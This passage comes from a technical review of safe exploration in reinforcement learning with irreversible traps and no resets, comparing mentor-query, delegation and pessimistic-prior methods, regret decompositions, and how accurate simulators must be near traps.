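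With high probability, SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode, and its policy approaches the best policy that stays within that budget. The proof assumes that the cautious policy stays safe from whatever state the learner has reached, and that similar states and actions have similar effects, within known limits. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on two sets of simulated control tasks, RWRL and SafetyGym, and on physical hardware. Starting from policies learned from stored data or in a simulator, it did substantially better than competing methods on both safety and reward.

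The method still relies on restarts, because each episode ends with a reset to a new initial state. Even when there is no disaster to undo, these resets get the learner out of states that are safe but useless. A robot wedged harmlessly behind a cupboard incurs no cost and earns no reward, so in a single run it could stay there forever without exceeding its budget. An average budget also offers less protection without restarts. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, about one episode in a hundred may end in a crash, and a learner that gets only one run can't start another episode afterwards.

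Some related methods need even more intervention. Wendl and colleagues mention one that relies on a person resetting the system at every time step, and another that needs an emergency stop that can "stop time" in any state.

### Delegating doubtful actions

Someone who knows the environment can provide the missing information when the learner needs it. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) asks for help once it has entered an irreversible state, so it needs someone who can get it out. If nobody can, the learner has to ask before it acts.

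In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can let an advisor choose the next action, and then observes the action and its result. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that reduce the best achievable long-run reward, and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. It can otherwise choose poorly, so a learner that always delegated might do badly.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off. It draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor might take the action under every one of them, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only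 safe actions. Otherwise, the learner lets the advisor choose the action.

In the running example, the advisor never chooses "go" in world A. Suppose it chooses "go" 10% of the time in world B. "Stay" is safe under both hypotheses, so the learner can choose it without help. Whenever the learner draws the hypothesis of world B and would choose "go", it delegates to the advisor. In world B, the advisor takes it to the better state after ten delegations on average. In world A, the advisor always stays, and each time it does, the learner lowers its probability of world B. If that probability started at 50%, it falls below 1% after 44 delegations. With a cut-off of 1%, the learner then drops world B and stays for good.

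The example also shows why the advisor must sometimes act optimally. If an overcautious advisor never went in world B, the learner would wrongly conclude that it was in world A.

Kosoy measures regret as 1 − γ times the difference between the best discounted value from the start state and the learner's value. Going at once in world A loses 0.9 for every γ, while the loss from a correctable mistake shrinks as γ approaches 1. The regret of Kosoy's learner falls at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), so the learner must almost always avoid the trap. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 100 million steps, these formulas give a regret of 1% and 100 delegations.

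Both formulas leave out factors that depend on the problem. Increasing the number of hypotheses from 2 to 100 makes the necessary horizon about 10¹¹ times longer for the same regret bound. The learner must also be designed for one particular γ, and the result does not cover how a single learner improves over time.

Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, let the learner ask for a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy, and an outside source runs it for some steps and reports what happens. From one such report on "go", the learner could tell whether it is in world A or world B. For a large class of environments with traps, their learner's regret is of order √T, and the number of outside steps it requests grows only like log T. However, the outside source must be able to run a policy that may end in a trap, so it is closer to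 a simulator than to an advisor.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Both of these methods require a finite number of states. A robot with a camera will probably never see exactly the same image twice, so it can't ask about every state once and remember the answers. Plaut and colleagues designed a method for environments with traps, no restarts and possibly infinitely many states.

At any step, their learner can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current state, and it gets the answer before acting. It knows nothing about the environment beforehand and doesn't use the rewards it receives, but it has a way to measure the distance between states and a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's.

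The key assumption is "local generalization". If the learner copies the action that the mentor chose in a nearby state, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's choice for the current state by at most L times the distance between the two states. The learner doesn't need to know L.

For two actions, the method works as follows:

1. The candidate policies take a weighted vote on what the mentor would do, and the learner draws a proposed action from the result.
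2. It looks through its record of unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help. If the mentor chose the proposed action in one within distance r of the current state, the learner takes the action.
3. If there is no such state, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the state and the answer to its record.
4. At a small fraction of steps, chosen at random, it also asks in order to check its candidates. Those that would have chosen differently lose weight.

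In world A, with a mentor who always stays, this learner never goes. Whenever the vote proposes "go", the record contains no state in which the mentor went, so the learner asks the mentor and then stays. In world B, with a mentor who goes, the learner asks on its first step and goes too. Its regret is zero in both worlds.

### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee by starting from an easier problem and extending the solution three times.

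The easy problem is to predict the mentor's action when the learner sees the right answer after every step. Known methods make about d · log T errors over T steps, where d measures how varied the candidate policies are. In the first reduction, the learner sees the answer at only about k of the T steps, chosen at random, which multiplies the number of errors by about T/k.

The second reduction adds the check for familiarity, which limits the harm from each error. A wrong action in a familiar state changes what happens next with probability at most L · r, so the total added risk of catastrophe is at most L · r times the number of errors. This part generalizes a result in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which covered safety but not reward.

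The third reduction turns a safety guarantee into a reward guarantee without changing the algorithm. It splits the regret into two parts. Action-based regret is what the learner loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states it visits. State-based regret is what it loses by reaching worse states than the mentor would have. If the learner goes in world A and the mentor would have stayed, the action-based part is 0.9 in total, and the state-based part is 0.9 for every step in the trap. Regret measured along the learner's own path leaves out the state-based part. Under this reduction, that part stays small because the learner is unlikely ever to depart from the mentor's path, and each step can lose at most 1 unit of reward.

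Suppose the agent takes a million steps, states are described by two numbers, L = 1, and the region is about one unit across. The estimates here ignore constants, logarithms and d. The method uses r = 0.01 and makes about 100,000 random checks. It makes about ten errors, each with at most a 1% chance of changing the outcome. The total chance of leaving the mentor's path is therefore at most about 10%, so the expected loss is at most about 100,000 units out of a million. Asking in unfamiliar states adds only about 10,000 queries, so most queries are random checks.

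### Rates and dimension

If n numbers describe each state, regret and queries both grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms and problem-dependent factors. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a query both tend to zero. The learner eventually does about as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks. Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for infinite state spaces with irreversible actions and no resets.

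The exponent is close to 1 when n is large, because the learner has to ask about examples from all over an n-dimensional space:

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Growth of regret and queries | Steps until both average 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 10²⁰² |

The guarantee is of no practical use even at ten dimensions, and a camera image has thousands. An older method for connected environments with infinitely many states has the same exponent, so the slow rate comes from the size of the space, not the traps. The newer method also needs a lot of computation because it must track many candidate policies. An initial set of recorded examples could help a great deal, since the learner would not have to ask questions across the whole space.

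### How good the mentor and the distance have to be

The guarantee measures the learner's regret against the mentor's performance, even if the mentor acts badly. If the mentor chooses to go in world A, the learner follows it into the trap and has no regret. The learner also has no regret if the mentor chooses to stay in world B, even though the learner then earns 100,000 units less over a million steps than it could have. Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor in the long run, but only because the advisor is always safe and sometimes optimal.

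The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts, which is realistic for a surgical robot that can pause, but less so for a car approaching a junction at speed, where waiting is itself an action. With n = 10, the learner could still ask questions on about half of the first million steps under the formula, so the mentor would have to be on call almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available.

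The assumption about distance, called local generalization, may be the hardest to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually indicate a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a learner that measures distance by size alone would treat two very different cases as alike and confidently copy the wrong action. They compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They can't drop it, because without it no learner can be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe, even with a mentor.

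Experiments suggest that learning when to ask for help is difficult. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studied a "novice" program that had mastered its training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones. At each step, a separate policy decided whether the novice or a simulated expert would act, and each step by the expert reduced the score. This policy had to be learned without access to the expert or the new tasks. The experiment covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks.

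No method was consistently best, and the policies they found fell well short of the best possible ones. Danesh and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by training a policy directly on the new tasks with the expert present. They attribute the gap mainly to the methods' reliance on overly simple policies. The experiment scored ordinary task performance, where a late request for help usually loses some reward, but in an environment with traps one late request could end the run.

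### Treating anything new as dangerous

An agent could instead judge novelty without measuring distances. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) start with a Bayesian agent whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. If a Bayesian learner in the running example believed that the trap in world A gave −999 per step instead of 0, it would go only if it gave world B a probability above 99.99%.

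The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value under its beliefs. If even the best policy's value, scaled by 1 − γ, falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the agent is confident again. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from their actions.

Ebtekar and Cohen define how new a moment is by the length of the shortest computer program that reads the agent's history and halts exactly at that moment. The first time the agent chooses "go" counts as very new because a short program can identify it. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has caused it, so the agent never chooses "go" if no mentor does.

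The required L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description. For a 100-bit description, L must be at least about 10³⁰ times an unknown constant. The bound on how often mentors have to step in for safety grows in proportion to L, so it is then far too large to guarantee the agent any independence. The random takeovers also decline slowly. With γ = 0.99, their published schedule leaves mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

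A second theorem limits how often the agent does clearly worse than its best mentor, but it compares the two starting from the situation the agent has already reached. Protection from traps therefore depends on the safety theorem, which assumes that mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this may be hard to ensure, because a mentor who takes over must continue from wherever the agent's earlier actions led.

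No computer can run the agent exactly, and the paper reports no experiments with an approximation. The agent avoids new outcomes whether they are good or bad, so if an outcome is simple to describe and its mentors never achieve it, the agent can't achieve it either. More adventurous mentors would widen the agent's options, but someone would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

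## What the views disagree about

Researchers who study exploration without restarts disagree about which losses should count against a learner, whether a simulator is accurate enough near a trap, and whether a learner can recognise a trap before entering it. They rarely dispute one another's theorems.

### Splitting the loss in two

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, split a learner's loss in a way that makes the first disagreement precise. Suppose that an optimal policy and the learner both start in state s_0 at step 0. Write E* for an average over the states the optimal policy reaches, and E^A for an average over the states the learner reaches. From step n onward, the optimal policy can expect E*[V*(s_n)] and the learner can expect E^A[V^A(s_n)]. Adding and subtracting E^A[V*(s_n)] splits the difference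 between them into two parts:

- state regret = E*[V*(s_n)] − E^A[V*(s_n)]
- residual regret = E^A[V*(s_n)] − E^A[V^A(s_n)]

State regret is the loss from being in a worse state than the optimal policy would have reached, even if the learner acts perfectly from then on. Residual regret is the loss from acting imperfectly from the state the learner is in. Discounting both to step 0 and adding the discounted loss before step n gives the whole loss from the start:

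V*(s_0) − V^A(s_0) = loss before n + γ^n · (state regret + residual regret).

For a learner in world A that stays for 100 steps and then goes, the parts are:

| Step n | Discounted loss before n | State regret | Residual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32.9 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 101 | 0.3 | 90 | 0 |
| 200 | 20.9 | 90 | 0 |

With discounting, every row adds up to 32.9. When the learner goes, the 90 units move from residual regret to state regret and stay there.

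Discounted regret adds up the residual regret along the learner's path, and the sample complexity of exploration counts the steps on which that regret exceeds ε. The γ-regret is closely related. A bound on any of these limits only the values in the last column, so the state regret can still be 90 at every step after the mistake.

### Is state regret a sunk cost?

Adelman and colleagues argue for judging a learner by its residual regret. They study Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one.

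In an example from Adelman and colleagues, the learner first chooses between two permanent states, then between two actions at every later step. It initially assigns almost all probability to the wrong environment, so it enters the worse state. The first reward there identifies the true environment, and from then on the learner takes the better action and earns 0.5 per step. An optimal policy would have earned 1 per step in the other state. The undiscounted loss therefore grows by 0.5 per step forever, although the learner has nothing left to learn. At γ = 0.99, its state regret is 50 and its residual regret is zero. Adelman and colleagues conclude that ordinary regret can fail to show that a learner has learned. They regard residual regret as the only part that a decision-maker at step n can still control.

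That is true at step n, but a designer chooses the algorithm before step 0, when no loss has occurred yet. At step 0, state regret is zero and residual regret is the entire loss from the start. A guarantee of low residual regret at that step would satisfy both sides. The existing guarantees cover either a sum over many steps, in which the first steps hardly matter, or the limit as n grows.

The paper's main theorem is of the second kind. It states that the residual regret of Thompson sampling shrinks exponentially with n, provided that every action in every state can lead to every state, with a transition density above a fixed minimum. Adelman and colleagues acknowledge that this condition rules out absorbing states, so the theorem does not cover the example they use to motivate it. They also assume that every action helps distinguish the possible environments. Worlds A and B violate both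 conditions, because the second state is permanent and "stay" looks the same in either world.

Where the theorem applies, state regret also vanishes, by a short argument that is not in the paper. Suppose there are ten states and every action leads to each of them with probability at least 1%. We can pair the random outcomes of the learner's run and the optimal run so that, at each step, they land in the same state with probability at least 10%. Once they do, they stay together as long as the learner acts optimally. If the learner is already acting optimally, the chance that the runs are still apart after 50 steps is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Comparing the learner with a policy that follows its own path would therefore have worked just as well in these environments. The theorem thus lacks the main advantage that Zamir and colleagues claim for comparisons along the learner's path, which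 is that they don't need such assumptions.

Leike uses the same connection in a more general proof. In a recoverable environment, state regret tends to zero by definition. If an agent's residual regret also tends to zero, its undiscounted regret is sublinear, under some conditions on the discounting. But sublinear regret does not imply that residual regret tends to zero. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and neither changes the state. A learner that picks the worse action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses just 20 units of reward in a million steps. But its residual regret is at least 1 at each of those steps, so it does not tend to zero.

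The state-based and action-based regret of Plaut and colleagues divide the loss in a similar way, but they use only immediate rewards and compare the agent with a mentor. If the mentor always stays, the learner in the table has no regret of either kind until it goes at step 100. Residual regret is already 32.9 at step 0, because the learner's own continuation includes the coming mistake. The larger difference is that Adelman and colleagues set aside the loss from worse states, while Plaut and colleagues use the mentor's help to keep it small.

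However, state regret does not always measure damage. Suppose again that "go" leads to a reward of 1 on each of 300 steps and 0 forever after. At γ = 0.99, the optimal policy chooses "go" immediately, and from step 301 it is in a state worth 0. A learner that has stayed is still in a state worth 94, so its state regret is −94. Anyone who cares about the long run would prefer this learner to the "optimal" policy. So the objective that the comparison policy optimizes matters as much as where it starts.

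A simulated experiment can measure both parts of the loss, but no experiment can settle which part ought to count. At step n, one copy of the run continues with the learner, and another switches to the optimal policy. The residual regret is the difference in value between these two copies, and the state regret is the difference between the second copy and a run that was optimal from the beginning. Residual regret is the right measure for someone who takes over a robot in the middle of its run, but someone choosing which algorithm to install needs the whole loss from step 0.

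### When eventual optimality is dangerous

Cohen and colleagues' theorem about asymptotically optimal agents shows that requiring residual regret to vanish everywhere can itself be dangerous. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proposes this criterion in a strong and a weak form. The strong form requires residual regret to tend to zero with probability 1. The weak form requires this only of the average residual regret over all steps so far, so exploration that sacrifices reward can continue if it becomes rare enough.

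Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly optimal agent, every event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers every event, and therefore any reasonable definition of destruction. For the weak form, they prove the same result, except that opportunities for the event may continue as long as they become rare.

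The theorem assumes that the agent cannot restart, that the guarantee must hold in every computable environment, and that the actual environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues note that the reward assumption is unnecessary for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including one based on Thompson sampling. But the assumption about environments matters, because an agent that can rule some out beforehand does not have to try everything.

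A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring without ruling anything out. Cohen and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing at first and may start paying 1 at some unknown step, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to its never paying. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action on the first step is worth at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop. If the action starts paying at step 1,000, this agent will never find out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent will.

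Leike and colleagues had already argued that the criterion is at fault. It gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, since every action is equally good once the agent is caught, and it makes the agent explore every trap in case one contains a high reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, also calls it a poor measure of optimality in general environments. Cohen and colleagues largely agree, calling the field's familiar goals unsuitable.

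Leike reviewed the alternatives to asymptotic optimality and found that no agent can achieve sublinear regret in general environments, that Pareto optimality is trivial because every policy has it, and that Bayes optimality depends heavily on the choice of prior. This left asymptotic optimality as the only nontrivial objective criterion that some agent could meet. The objection to it would be much stronger if there were a replacement that a trapped agent fails, but Leike left finding one as an open question.

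Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent should eventually do at least as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf. Plaut and colleagues object that earlier reward guarantees for agents with mentors still do not count the agent's past errors against it. Comparing the agent with a mentor instead of an optimal policy does not remove state regret if the comparison still begins from whatever state the agent has reached.

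### Simulators near a trap

Cohen and colleagues list simulated exploration, for example by driving agents, among the standard approaches to safety. Plaut and colleagues doubt that training in controlled settings can be enough, because a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment. The safety of simulated training depends heavily on how well the simulator represents rare, irreversible transitions, which are the hardest to get right.

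Data on irrecoverable states are scarce because recording a case may mean losing a machine, and careful operators avoid the places where such accidents happen. Ordinary accuracy tests also tend to miss a simulator's failure to model these states. A simulator that leaves out a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering one still predicts the next state correctly 99.9% of the time. Planning makes the error worse because an action looks better than it is when the simulator omits its worst outcome, so the planner is more likely to choose it. A learner can correct most other errors from experience, but it discovers this one only after it is trapped.

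The running example shows how accurate the simulator has to be. Suppose that "stay" has a small probability p at each step of taking the learner to a state with a reward of 0, and the simulator omits this. If that state is permanent, the true value of staying is

0.9/(1 − γ + γp),

instead of 0.9/(1 − γ), which is 90. The table compares the permanent trap with an interruption that lasts ten steps on average before the learner returns:

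| | Ten-step interruption | Permanent trap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest p for a value within 1 of 90 (γ = 0.99) | 1 in 810 | 1 in 8,800 |
| Accident-free real steps needed to confirm this | 2,400 | 26,400 |
| Largest p for a loss of 1% over a million steps | 1 in 990 | 1 in 50 million |
| Accident-free real steps needed to confirm this | 3,000 | 150 million |

The numbers of real steps assume that it takes about 3/p trials without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of an accident is below p. Under discounting, the simulator has to be about 11 times more accurate for the trap than for the interruption. Over a million undiscounted steps, it has to be about 50,000 times more accurate, and confirming this directly would take 150 times as many steps as the run.

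The discounted figure also suggests that the general theory is not overly cautious here, since Jamieson's worst-case condition is only about twice as strict as this example requires. At the same accuracy, the condition allows errors in the next-state probabilities that add up to 0.0001. A simulator that leaves out a trap with a probability of 1 in 8,800 has errors that add up to 0.00023, because it gives too little probability to the trap and too much to the safe state.

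Cohen and colleagues also argue that an algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one that assumes every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically in the real world. In a simulator that leaves out the traps, every mistake is recoverable, however accurate the simulator is in other respects.

A useful test would check the simulator's predictions of irreversible transitions against reality. Engineers could drive expendable robots towards an edge at various speeds, including speeds they did not use to build the simulator, and check whether it predicts how many fall. Accurate predictions would justify more confidence than a low average error, because they would show that the simulator represents the cause of the falls. Such tests are practical for small drones but not for surgery, and they can cover only the traps someone has thought of.

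### Recognising a trap before entering it

What the learner observes before it goes doesn't depend on whether it is in world A or world B, so no method can recognise the trap. Plaut and colleagues assume that what a mentor does in one state is a good guide to what is safe in similar states. This assumption is compatible with the two-world argument, which applies only to pairs of worlds that the learner can't rule out beforehand. The assumption rules out some pairs, such as two worlds that are the same in every nearby state but differ sharply in the present one.

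Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that people routinely transfer knowledge between similar situations. But their method detects whether a state is unfamiliar, not whether it is a trap.

A learner in a single run has little basis for telling permanent traps from recoverable states, because it has never experienced a permanent trap. The first one would have ended its useful run. Examples of traps have to come from other runs or from someone who knows about them. Near misses might also help. For example, a person who survives serious food poisoning may take more care with food afterwards. Plaut and colleagues suggest this kind of learning as a topic for future work, but their present model does not include it.

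A mentor may not recognise traps either. Cohen and colleagues believe that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed them. An agent that imitates the mentor would then be safer than one that relies on the mentor to veto dangerous proposals.

How much a warning sign is worth depends on how often it appears in each world. Suppose the learner goes at once unless it sees a warning, and never goes if it sees one. If the warning appears with probability h in world A and f in world B, the expected loss is 90(1 − h) in A and 9f in B:

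| Warning | h (world A) | f (world B) | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the trap, at the best rate | 91% | 91% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Given for anything new | 100% | 100% | 0 | 9 |
| Slightly informative | 95% | 85% | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Highly informative | 99% | 20% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The two-world argument applies whenever h equals f, and in those cases no learner can bring both losses below 8.2. A learner that relies on a detector of unfamiliar states avoids the trap in world A, but the detector gives the same warning in world B, so the learner never finds the better state there. A learner can do well in both worlds only if something it can observe beforehand is more common near traps than near harmless or useful changes.

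The experiments so far show little about how often irrecoverable states come with a reliable warning sign. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated Mars rover had one built in, because it could detect craters from a distance. In the robot experiments of Wu and colleagues, a script identified unrecoverable scenes only after the accident.

A more informative experiment would use pairs of environments that are equally unfamiliar to the learner. In one environment of each pair, a new action leads to a trap, and in the other it leads to a permanent improvement. Some pairs would include a visible sign of the difference, such as a steep drop, and others would not. The test traps should differ in kind from those in the training data, and only the first encounter should count, since a learner in a single run gets no second one. If no learner enters a trap in 300 independent first encounters, the risk of entering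 one on a first encounter is below 1% with 95% confidence.

In the pairs without a visible sign, h and f can differ only by chance, so any clear difference would mean that the experiment had revealed the answer. In the pairs with a visible sign, a method that recognises traps would warn much more often before the trap than before the improvement. A method that warns equally often before both is only detecting novelty, even if it rarely gets trapped.
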